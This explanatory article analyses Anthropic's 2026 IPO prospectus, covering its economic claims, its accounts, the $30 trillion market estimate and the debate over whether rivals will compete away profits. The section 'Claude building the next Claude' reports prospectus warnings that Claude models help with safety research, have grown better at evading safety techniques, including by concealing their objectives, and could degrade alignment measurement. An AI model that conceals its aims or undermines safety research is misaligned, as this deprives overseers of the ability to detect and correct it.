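# Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and the claim that AI will change the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet

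## The prospectus and how it became public

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Before an IPO, a US company must publish a prospectus that describes its business, its accounts and the risks to investors. In late September, the news agency Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Its reporter Echo Wang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* that the company was betting on AI to change the world economy more deeply than industrialization, electricity and the internet. Anthropic was then five years old, and its revenue for the previous year was less than $5 billion.

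### The company and its legal form

*Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) recounts that former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 after falling out with OpenAI over its direction and governance. One of the founders, Dario Amodei, is Anthropic's chief executive.

Anthropic mostly sells metered use of its models. A business connects its own software to Claude, directly or through a cloud provider, and pays for each token, a word or piece of a word that the models read or write. Using the later public filing, the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) put this usage billing at about $3.8 billion in 2025, or 83 percent of revenue (*Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, 2026). Anthropic also sells products built on the models, including the chat service Claude.ai and Claude Code, an agent that reads a customer's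 code, edits the files and runs commands.

Under metering, revenue rises or falls with the amount of work customers hand over, even if their contracts don't change. By the time of the public filing, more than 11,900 customers were spending at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 of them were spending more than $10 million. But two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and Anthropic warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could stop spending.

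Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware offers to companies that want a stated social purpose alongside profit. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the particular public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. The law does not fix how much weight each of the three gets, so the board may give up some profit for the public benefit. People who buy the shares will have little say in how the board strikes this balance. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries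 50.1 percent of the vote on most other questions.

### What a prospectus is for

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, which taught investors that they should be told the risks beforehand. In the United States, the prospectus is the main part of a registration statement, Form S-1, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC reviews the filing and can ask for changes, but it doesn't vouch for the result. According to a notice on the cover, no regulator has approved the shares or checked that the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and claiming otherwise is a crime.

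The threat of lawsuits is the main check on the prospectus's accuracy. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sell the shares.

This gives the people who draft a prospectus two motives. They write at length about the company's promise because investors will pay more if they believe in its future, and about its risks because a buyer will struggle to sue over a danger the company disclosed in advance. Chakravorti gives the length of Anthropic's risk section as 69,800 words out of roughly 240,000, close to a third of the filing. One listed risk is that Anthropic's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

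Statements about the future have a special position in all this. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 is a fact, and the company either reported it correctly or did not. A belief about what AI will do to the economy is a forward-looking statement, and when such a prediction fails, US courts generally don't hold the company liable if it held the belief honestly and set specific warnings beside it. (Congress gave listed companies a statutory shield for their forecasts in 1995 but left IPOs out of it, so a company selling shares for the first time has all the more reason to pile up warnings.)

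Anthropic therefore takes little legal risk by saying that AI will change the economy more than electricity did, and even less by listing many dangers. Neither statement alone is good evidence of what its managers privately expect, though both may be sincere. As Nolan pointed out, Anthropic had been vocal about the dangers of AI for some time, and the leaked draft's reference to "existential risks to humanity" was consistent with that.

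### From confidential draft to first trade

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. The confidential route lets a company go through the SEC's review and answer its questions before rivals and customers can read the company's accounts. The rules limit what such an announcement can include, and this one gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic said the filing gave it the option of going public, but did not commit to doing so. Investors in its latest private funding round had valued the company at just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*.

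According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company that files confidentially must publish its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares to large investors. If everything had gone to plan, the public would have first seen the document then.

Reuters published Wang's report earlier, on September 28, and Anthropic declined to comment on it. The Korea Times ran the story under the agency's name, as Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), on the morning of September 29, Seoul time. The newspaper added a summary box that placed $518 billion of computing obligations in the next year, apparently because the agency's first text had "in coming year" where a copy quoted two days later has "in coming years".

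Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26. It was 338 pages long, left the price and number of shares blank, and included accounts only through the end of June. Some readers suspected the company of hiding a weak third quarter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He argued that the quarter had closed only 26 days earlier, which was too little time to prepare full statements to the standard of an S-1, and he expected the figures in the next amendment. The figures came out on November 2. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter.

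The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, which allowed Anthropic to sell the shares. They began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed. Buyers in the offering had paid $83 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the offering the largest IPO in history.

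"Anthropic's prospectus" can therefore mean the leaked draft, the October filing or the amended November version, and the figures differ between them. The net loss figures cover different periods: $42 billion for all of 2025, $81 billion for the first half of 2026, and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

### The 2025 accounts

The first of those losses made headlines in September. Reuters reported the 2025 accounts in round numbers, and the table adds the more exact figures that Nolan and Huxiu published.

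| Anthropic in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.585 |
| Operating expenses | 12.65 |
| Compute and infrastructure (part of operating expenses) | 7.33 |
| Operating loss | 8.06 |
| Fair-value charge | 34.31 |
| Net loss | 41.97 |

Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. The operating loss, which is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue before any financing items, had also grown, from $2.98 billion in 2024. Anthropic had about $2.76 in operating costs for every dollar of revenue. Compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run the models) cost more than the company's total revenue.

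The increase from an $8 billion loss to a $42 billion one came mostly from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, rather than from running the business. Anthropic had raised part of its money through these instruments, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 with the right to swap the loan for ten shares, which trade at $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the investor's claim is worth $500. A company that records its notes at fair value, meaning their current worth, must then raise the debt on its books from $100 to $500. It reports the $400 difference as a loss, although no money has left the company. When the investor converts, the company hands over ten shares and the debt disappears.

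That is the fair-value charge, and it made up more than four-fifths of Anthropic's net loss for 2025. (The charge and the operating loss add up to slightly more than the net loss, so smaller items must have brought in about $0.4 billion.) The charge grows when investors decide that the company is worth more, which is the opposite of what most people expect of a loss. Older shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company than if it had waited and sold the same shares at the higher price, but this doesn't use up the company's cash.

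The loss is easy to mistake for cash spent. Nolan's September 29 article described Anthropic as "burning cash" and gave the $42 billion loss as the amount, although Wang had explained the charge further down in the Reuters report.

According to Huxiu's figures from the public filing, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime by the end of June 2026 and had accumulated losses of $132.9 billion. It held $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments, so by a rough calculation it had used up less than $10 billion in five years. If the losses had all been cash, only about $8 billion would have remained. Mowshowitz concluded from the same numbers that Anthropic "has spent very little money".

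Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, even though its operations brought in about $3.9 billion more cash than they used. That cash figure is also incomplete, because it leaves out what the company spends on buildings and equipment. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a nine-month net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Operating losses over the same nine months were roughly $1.3 billion.

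The operating loss is the better guide to how the business is doing, though it doesn't measure cash spent either. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. No such adjustment turns the 2025 loss into a profit. That year Anthropic had $4.6 billion of revenue and $12.65 billion of operating costs, most of them for computing, and it was preparing to buy far more computing.

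### The comparison in Reuters's words

Figures from the accounts in the draft prospectus became public in September. The claim about economic history came less directly, through Wang's opening sentence, which says Anthropic is placing a "massive bet" on AI changing the world economy "more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet". Wang attributed this to the prospectus but did not put any of it in quotation marks. The wording, including "bet", is the journalist's summary.

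For the next four weeks, most people had only that summary to go on. John Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, copied the Reuters sentence to his technology blog on September 30, praised it as a clear opening and then argued that it understated how extreme the company's position was. He didn't quote the original wording of the claim. The public filing later confirmed Reuters's main point that Anthropic had named industrialization, electricity and the internet, and it showed that the company had also named semiconductors.

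## What the prospectus says AI will do to the economy

The writers who quoted the October filing at length mostly passed over its comparison with earlier technologies and chose passages that put the case more generally. The blogger Stephen Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, closed his post with one that calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". The Harvard historian Jill Lepore (莱波雷, 2026), in *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化*, quoted another. In it, Anthropic describes the spread of AI through the world economy as one of the greatest opportunities in history to improve how people live and work, and says it has only just begun. (Her essay appeared on the Chinese site ifeng in translation, so the sense of her quotations is more reliable than their exact words.)

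Both claims are weaker than Reuters's summary. A technology can be one of the most consequential in history and still rank behind electricity.

Only one of the sentences that Turner and Lepore quote explicitly ranks AI above earlier technologies, and it is about harm. In the letter at the front of the filing, the founders write that AI's economic value may be accompanied by disruption like that caused by earlier technologies, "but greater in magnitude". This is close to Reuters's comparison, except that the founders say "may" and are comparing the disruption rather than the benefit.

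It is also unclear what it would take for one technology to change an economy more "profoundly" than another. Anthropic's claim could be true of working life even if growth stayed ordinary. For example, if AI made legal drafting almost free, lawyers would spend their days quite differently, but drafting would count for very little in national output, because statisticians weight each service by what people pay for it.

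### Intelligence as something people can make

Anthropic's case starts from the claim, made in a passage that Lepore quotes, that human beings can now make intelligence for the first time.

If computing could do the work of a skilled person, the supply of skilled work would depend on how fast people could build data centers. A company that needs a hundred more engineers now has to train them or hire them away from somebody else, and the world's supply of engineers grows only about as fast as universities can graduate them. The supply of chips and data centers can grow much faster. Steam engines and electric motors took over physical effort, and computers took over a lot of clerical work, but people still had to decide what to do with the machines. An AI that could also make those decisions would be a different sort of invention, and comparing it with industrialization would not be absurd.

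Anthropic's stated goal is to build this kind of AI, which it calls "powerful AI". Lepore points out that the filing avoids the better-known terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", which she considers vague and contested. According to the definition she reports, powerful AI matches or exceeds the cognitive abilities of top human experts in most professional and scientific fields and can interact with the physical world through robots and other devices.

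The definition covers what the system can do but not what happens to the economy. An AI could meet it while most hospitals, courts and building firms went on much as before, because they had not reorganized their work or because the law required a human signature. The word "most" also matters, because the tasks AI can't do could still delay the results. If AI outperformed every expert at designing drugs but couldn't make clinical trials go faster, patients would still have to wait for the trials. Much of any economy consists of building, moving, growing and caring for things, so the part about robots also has to come true for the effect to be as large as Anthropic suggests.

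### Medicine and growth

The founders' firmest prediction is about medicine. They believe that AI "will profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". They are more cautious about the results, saying that AI will "potentially" cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases.

Anthropic also offers some evidence. According to a passage in Turner's post, it has started to make biological discoveries directly with Claude, including a "molecular machine" (a molecule or cluster of molecules that does a mechanical job inside a cell). The company states the discovery as fact but is less certain about its usefulness, writing that it "might have the potential" to become a new biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". Even a good tool can take a long time to reach patients. The gene-editing method CRISPR took about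 eleven years to get from the key laboratory paper of 2012 to the first approved treatment. Anthropic argues that AI will shorten such delays, but one discovery can't show whether it will.

Anthropic attaches a condition to its claim about the whole economy, writing that AI could "greatly increase economic growth rates" "if managed well". In the same sentence, the company lists faster science, possible cures for major diseases and answers to problems that generations of people have failed to solve.

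Anthropic doesn't specify in this sentence who has to manage AI. It could be Anthropic itself, the US government, or every company and country that uses AI. This makes the claim almost impossible to refute. If economic growth stays at its current rate, a defender can answer that people managed AI badly, or that Anthropic only wrote "could". The prediction about medicine could more easily be proved wrong, since progress in biology might not speed up.

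"Greatly increase" also covers a wide range of growth rates. A world economy growing by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 6 percent it doubles in about 12, which most economists would call an astonishing change, and at 20 percent in less than four. Anthropic's phrase fits both of the faster rates. None of the passages that Turner and Lepore quote gives a rate or a date.

Lepore also quotes a phrase from Anthropic about markedly accelerating global economic growth and greatly improving the quality of life of people around the world. She writes that the company claims it will do this, but the word "will" is outside her quotation marks, so Anthropic may have been more cautious.

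### From software to laboratories and robots

For AI to raise growth, many industries have to use it, and so far Anthropic's best-known product for businesses is a coding agent. Software is an unusually easy place to start because code is text, a test can show within seconds whether it works, and a programmer can undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version, which a nurse or a bricklayer can't do.

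Anthropic tells investors that it will expand its own data centers to supply computing for existing and new markets. Lepore quotes the company's list of markets, which ranges from health care and the life sciences to robotics and the physical world. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic puts its potential market at more than $30 trillion.

The most concrete part of this plan concerns laboratories. Anthropic describes a hardware standard that lets AI agents control microscopes, ready-made robotic arms and liquid handlers, which measure out and move small amounts of fluid. An agent with this equipment could mix a set of samples, look at the results under the microscope and choose the next set, without a person at the bench. Lepore takes this to mean that Claude and its tools will soon be able to run entire laboratories on their own.

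Her interpretation goes well beyond the sentence she quotes. Anthropic says that agents can now operate the instruments. It would take much more evidence to show that they choose good experiments, notice a contaminated sample or save a drug company money. The step from one working laboratory to health care as a whole is even larger, and Anthropic presents it as a belief about the future.

### Claude building the next Claude

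Anthropic also tells investors that each new version of Claude contributes directly to developing the next one. It repeats the point in its risk section, saying that the models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do the company's research, including safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic presents all of this as present fact.

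According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI with less and less human help. He reported that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The loop would explain why AI might change the economy quickly as well as deeply. Early steam engines helped produce more steam power by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but they couldn't design better engines. If Claude can do a good part of the work of improving Claude, each improvement could make the next one come sooner.

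How much sooner depends on the work that AI can't yet do. Suppose AI does half the work in a research project, ten times as fast as people would. The project then takes 55 percent of the original time, so it goes less than twice as fast. If AI does nine-tenths of the work at that speed, the project takes 19 percent of the original time and goes about five times as fast. AI could therefore write nearly all of Anthropic's code and still speed up the company's progress only moderately, if the researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips or deciding what to try. Investors can't tell from the phrase "a large and growing share" which of these cases applies.

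Anthropic warns that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards, as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, a commentary on P.M. Carpenter's political blog (2026). In that case, its models could become more capable faster than its safety measures improved. Anthropic also warns that a flaw in one model could pass into the next, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" in ways that are hard to detect or repair.

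The models also do some of the safety research, so a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could damage the research that should expose the problem. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". So Anthropic may struggle to observe the process it relies on to stay ahead of its rivals.

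### What Anthropic concedes

Carpenter found one of Anthropic's bluntest warnings on page 186 of the prospectus, where Anthropic writes that the rapid advance of AI "will impact the economy and society in ways that could create significant disruption". Anthropic presents the impact as certain and the disruption as possible. The warning comes long after the risk section ends, so it is harder to explain as legal habit.

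The same passage contains a warning that AI could concentrate power and wealth "both within and between countries". This is fully compatible with higher growth. An economy can double in size while most of the gain goes to the owners of a few companies, and a reader who takes "greatly increase economic growth rates" to mean that most people will be better off has added something to the text. (The phrase about the quality of life of people around the world does promise wider gains, but not how the gains would reach them.)

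In their letter, the founders also write that AI has unusually large externalities, which are effects on people who are neither buying nor selling. If a university uses Claude to find a treatment, Anthropic earns the price of the tokens and the patients get most of the benefit. If a criminal uses Claude to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed. The founders say that encouraging the good effects and preventing the bad ones therefore conflicts to some extent with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company", and with the way listed companies normally govern themselves. The point about governance reads like a justification for giving a trust and the founders most of the votes. But it is odd to tell prospective shareholders this, because it implies that Anthropic might sometimes do the right thing at their expense.

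Anthropic also tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. According to Nolan, it connects the danger to misuse, weapons and highly autonomous systems, and warns that such systems could cause harm "at scale without human intervention". It also warns that the losses from a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Lepore noted another risk in the prospectus, that public fear of such a disaster could hurt Anthropic's reputation and brand even if Claude never causes one.

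These warnings concern the same capabilities as the promises. In another passage that Lepore quotes, Anthropic describes building AI as harnessing cognition itself, and says that people can use anything so powerful for good or for ill. An AI that can invent a vaccine could also give someone a lot of help in making a pathogen. The promises and the warnings both assume that the technology will become as capable as Anthropic believes, so it is hard to fully accept one and dismiss the other as marketing.

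The evidence for that assumption covers less than the vision does. The factual statements these writers quote are about Claude's contribution to Anthropic's own code and research, a discovery in biology, the control of laboratory instruments, and criminals who have already used AI in major cyberattacks. None of them includes a measured effect on the output of an industry or a country.

### Dario Amodei's essays

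Amodei had already made many of these points in two long essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The first is mostly about what could go right with AI and the second about what could go wrong, and the prospectus covers both.

The term "powerful AI" comes from the 2024 essay, and Amodei repeated his definition in 2026. He described a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write extremely good novels and use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It would work on its own for days or weeks, run as millions of copies and think perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a human. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

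The prospectus keeps the core of the definition but softens the comparison, from a Nobel Prize winner to top human experts. It also keeps the connection to the physical world, which in Amodei's version meant that the AI could control robots and laboratory equipment by computer. The definition as Lepore gives it omits the copies and the speed. These may matter most for the economy, because one more brilliant scientist would hardly change a large country's growth figures, but several million might.

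The filing's list of diseases is also close to the one in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei covered infectious disease, cancer, genetic disease, Alzheimer's and heart disease. He thought powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and that this might double the human lifespan. The sentence Turner quotes from the prospectus includes neither claim.

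Amodei was equally specific about growth. In 2024 he described a "dream scenario" in which the economies of developing countries would grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to invent. In 2026 he recalled having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible, and he no longer limited this to developing countries. That is a considerably bigger claim, because rich countries have no one to copy. Poor countries can grow fast by adopting what rich ones already have, which is how several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods.

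The passages that Turner and Lepore quote replace those numbers with the phrase "greatly increase economic growth rates." The change may have more to do with the legal risk of making forecasts in an IPO than with Amodei's opinions.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei repeated an earlier prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he asked what economic prospects most people would have in a world that grew so fast. The founders' letter refers only to "economic disruption" and doesn't mention jobs, percentages or years, though it says any such disruption will be greater than anything earlier technologies caused.

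## The estimate of a market above $30 trillion

To judge what a share is worth, an investor needs an estimate of revenue, which growth rates like the ones in Amodei's essays don't provide. Companies going public often start with a total addressable market, the yearly revenue they could earn if they won every possible sale. In late August 2026, two months before Anthropic's public filing, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was likely to put its own figure above $30 trillion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, the newspaper's sources were people familiar with the matter, who said the numbers could still change.

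A total addressable market is all the spending a company could compete for, not a forecast of its revenue. If the people of a town spend $2 million a year on bread, every bakery there has an addressable market of $2 million, whatever its size. Reuters separately reported that Anthropic forecast revenue of about $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, which is less than 1 percent of the reported market.

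It is less clear that Anthropic stood by the number in public. The cover of its October filing has no market estimate. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, picked out the filing's most striking figures the next morning and didn't mention a market estimate either. Whether the number appears in the prospectus matters because buyers would find it much harder to sue over what unnamed people told a newspaper than over a prospectus. It is safest to treat the $30 trillion as the Journal's account of a planned pitch.

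### Counting work instead of software

A conventional estimate would start from what customers already spend on similar products. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who put spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. If that were Anthropic's market, it would be about a twentieth of the reported size.

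The Journal's sources said Anthropic had instead started from all the work that AI models could do. For example, an accounting firm might spend $10,000 a year on software and $1 million on accountants. A software company would normally count the $10,000. If AI could do 40 percent of the accountants' work, Anthropic's method would count $400,000.

The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki explained the reasoning behind the estimate in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (Nolan, 2026). Older software made an accountant faster, but the firm still needed the accountant. If Claude can write a program from start to finish, he said, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

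A rough calculation shows how much work the estimate has to include. Nolan gives the output of the whole world as $120 trillion a year. By the International Labour Organization's estimates, a little over half of world income goes to labor, which makes about $62 trillion. To get to $30 trillion, AI would have to be capable of about half of all the paid work in the world. If it could do a quarter, the market would be about $15 trillion, and if it could do a tenth, about $6 trillion. (Anthropic's bankers may have used quite different inputs, but any method based on pay has to end up near the same share.)

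Half of the world's work, measured by pay, is much less than half of its working hours. An hour of a New York lawyer's time counts for as much as weeks of farm labor in a poor country, and a lot of highly paid work happens at a screen. So half isn't absurd as a ceiling if AI becomes as capable as Anthropic expects, though it doesn't describe how much work customers can hand over to Claude today. If the estimate leaves out China, where Anthropic doesn't sell its models and the economy is worth roughly $20 trillion a year, AI would have to be able to do nearly 60 percent of the remaining work to reach the same total.

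Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, thought the number was ridiculous. He pointed out that the yearly output of the United States is $32.5 trillion, and he called such claims nonsense that helps Wall Street take money from unwitting investors. His comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells to much of the world, and $30 trillion is only about a quarter of world output. Still, all the pay in the United States adds up to well under $30 trillion, so even an AI that could do every American job would not justify the estimate.

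### Uber, WeWork and SpaceX

Other companies had made similar claims before selling shares, though Anthropic's is the largest of the four here.

| Company | Year | Market estimate | What the company counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeWork | 2019 | $3 trillion | Office space |
| Uber | 2019 | $6 trillion | Travel by private car and public transport |
| SpaceX | 2026 | $28.5 trillion | Mostly AI ($26.5 trillion) |
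| Anthropic | 2026 | Above $30 trillion | Work that AI models could do |

The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the latest year. Anthropic's reported market is more than twelve times that amount.

Uber counted every mile that people travel by car, bus or train, including drives to the supermarket in their own cars. Five years later, in 2024, customers spent about $163 billion through Uber, under 3 percent of the $6 trillion. Uber's own revenue was about $44 billion, because most of the fares went to the drivers. The company had nevertheless become solidly profitable.

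WeWork, which rented out shared offices, abandoned its 2019 offering after investors looked closely at its losses and governance. It listed in 2021 by merging with a publicly traded company, although The Next Web wrote that it never made it to market, and it filed for bankruptcy two years later. An investor comparing the two market estimates in 2019 would have learned very little about which company would survive.

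SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, called its market the "largest actionable" one in "human history". Before SpaceX's June offering, the New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran said the AI part of that market, estimated at $26.5 trillion, was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". Anthropic's figure is at least $3.5 trillion higher than that part and, as The Next Web noted, $1.5 trillion higher than SpaceX's total.

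The estimates from SpaceX and Anthropic also overlap. If both companies' models could do the same legal work, both companies can count it, but a law firm will pay for it only once. Each company calculates its figure as if it will win everything, so an investor who owns shares in both can't add the two figures together.

Brunicki expected professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a sort of mission statement. They would build their own cash-flow models from the company's contracts, current markets and the products it was about to release, and look about five years ahead. He thought small investors were more likely to take the $30 trillion at face value.

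### From wages to revenue

Even if AI could do all of this work, its sellers would not collect what people now earn for it. Suppose a company pays somebody $100 to check a contract, and an AI model can do it equally well for a little under $5 of computing. The task adds $100 to the addressable market. A seller with no rivals might charge $90, but if a competitor has an equally good model, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to cost, at about $5. The seller then spends nearly all of its $5 of revenue on computing, and the customer keeps the other $95.

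At that price, AI could do all $30 trillion of the work and the companies selling it would take in $1.5 trillion between them. That is less than the 191 technology companies already earn. The rest of the gain would go to AI's customers, and to their own customers if competition made them cut prices too. Anthropic could therefore be right about the economy while its shareholders got a rather small part of the benefit. (The economist William Nordhaus found that this is what usually happened with past inventions in the United States.)

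The example leaves out some things that would change the result. A company that can check a contract for $5 may check many contracts it used to sign unread. If it buys twenty checks for each one it bought before, the seller's revenue returns to $100. But many customers will still want a person to review the AI's work. If that review costs $30, the AI is worth at most $70 to them, even if there is only one seller.

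Anthropic could meet its own forecast with far less than $30 trillion of work. If it could charge 5 cents for each dollar of wages, it would reach $200 billion of revenue once Claude was doing $4 trillion worth of work, roughly an eighth of the reported market. At 20 cents, $1 trillion of work would be enough. Doubling the price would raise revenue as much as doubling the amount of work, and would raise profit much more, because it requires no extra computing.

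### The case that rivals will compete the profits away

In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong expects prices to end up near cost. He calls this the "Airline Scenario", in which a technology is enormously useful but earns its providers almost nothing. He argues that a rival can produce something close to the best model within months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will then push prices toward zero.

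Rivals can catch up through distillation, which means training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. The rival pays for the answers but not for the research behind the expensive model. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this is already happening. According to Fried, 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation. Anthropic would like to stop these customers, but it would lose around $2 billion of its roughly $33 billion in revenue by doing so.

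DeLong also worries that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending heavily on AI to protect their existing businesses, and so can accept very low profits on the models. Anthropic would then be competing with companies that don't need to make money from their models. It also depends on three of them to reach customers. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies collect a fee on the sales and also sell computing power to Anthropic.

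DeLong does expect somebody to earn lasting profits. He thinks the value lies in trusted data, reliable ways of working, and possibly the software that turns a model's answers into something a business can depend on. Brunicki made a similar point to Nolan, saying that companies might choose models built for their own industry on top of cheaper open-source systems. Garfinkle also saw a risk that AI would become a commodity, and she was struck that Anthropic had spent over $3 billion on marketing in six months.

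Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, focuses on the cost of staying ahead. When the investor Gavin Baker claimed in August that Anthropic was making money on every token, Marcus replied that this might be true of running a finished model, but that it left out the cost of training the next one. Unlike railway tracks, which can be used for decades, an AI model is out of date within months, so he counts training as a permanent cost of the business. He guessed that Anthropic made no profit once that cost was included.

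The October filing allows a rough test of that guess. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*. Its costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which $9.7 billion went to computing for research and model development, according to Garfinkle. Without that spending, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $9 billion. Baker and Marcus could both be right for that period, because customers paid far more than it cost to serve them, but Anthropic spent all of the difference, and slightly more, on developing models.

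DeLong isn't sure that this helps Marcus's case. If models have to be replaced every few months because new ones are so much better, customers are also getting more for their money, and the few leading companies may be able to charge for the improvement. Training a model costs about the same whether it serves a thousand customers or a million, so rapid growth could pay for the training even if each model has a short life. DeLong complains that Marcus offers a guess instead of the calculation his argument needs.

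DeLong is equally critical of his own forecasts. He admits he was badly wrong to expect Google and Facebook to remain good but limited businesses. He still believes that AI models will become a commodity, but concedes that this is "an assumption, not something demonstrated".

### The reply from growth and demand

Anthropic's sales are the obvious evidence against the pessimists' view. Almazora puts its revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI at an annual rate of about $100 billion, roughly a fifteenth of Bajarin's figure for business software. If sales keep growing at close to this pace, they will soon exceed what businesses spend on software, and the money will have to come from elsewhere, such as payrolls. Counting only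 software budgets may therefore underestimate the market, even if $30 trillion is far too large.

According to DeLong's summary, Marcus thought the second quarter of 2026 was an anomaly, caused by a passing fashion for using as many tokens as possible and by unusual demand from SpaceX. He expected Chinese open-weight models and a price war to follow. Revenue grew about 144 percent in the second quarter and nearly 50 percent in the third, so growth slowed sharply, but the second quarter was not the peak.

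Fast growth doesn't prove that a company can keep its prices up. Airlines have carried more and more passengers while earning very little on each. Better evidence would be customers who stay with Anthropic when something cheaper is available, and there is a good economic argument for staying. Suppose a cheap model does a task for $1 but fails 15 percent of the time, and each failure costs $100 to fix. Each task then costs $16 on average. A better model that charges $5 and fails 5 percent of the time brings the average down to $10, so a sensible customer would pay five times the price for it.

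As the models improve, the same argument begins to favor the cheap one. If the cheap model fails only 2 percent of the time and the better one 1 percent, their real costs are $3 and $6, and the customer should switch to the cheap one. Anthropic's prices depend on whether customers keep finding harder work for the newest model, because cheaper models may eventually become good enough for any given task. AI that can take on week-long projects would give customers plenty of harder work, but a company that mostly wants its emails summarized has little reason to pay extra.

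The third quarter provided something close to a test of this. Mowshowitz connected the slower growth to a "rough patch" in Claude's quality relative to its rivals, when users disliked several new Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers care a great deal about having the best model. It also seems that they don't care much who makes it, and that Anthropic has to win them again with every release.

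The customer figures can also support either side. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more. Those Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Bajarin concluded that "we are so early", and spending clearly has a lot of room to grow. But a company has little reason to shop around over such a small share of its costs. If Claude took over enough work to make the $30 trillion relevant, the bill would be large enough for the company to compare Claude with cheaper models.

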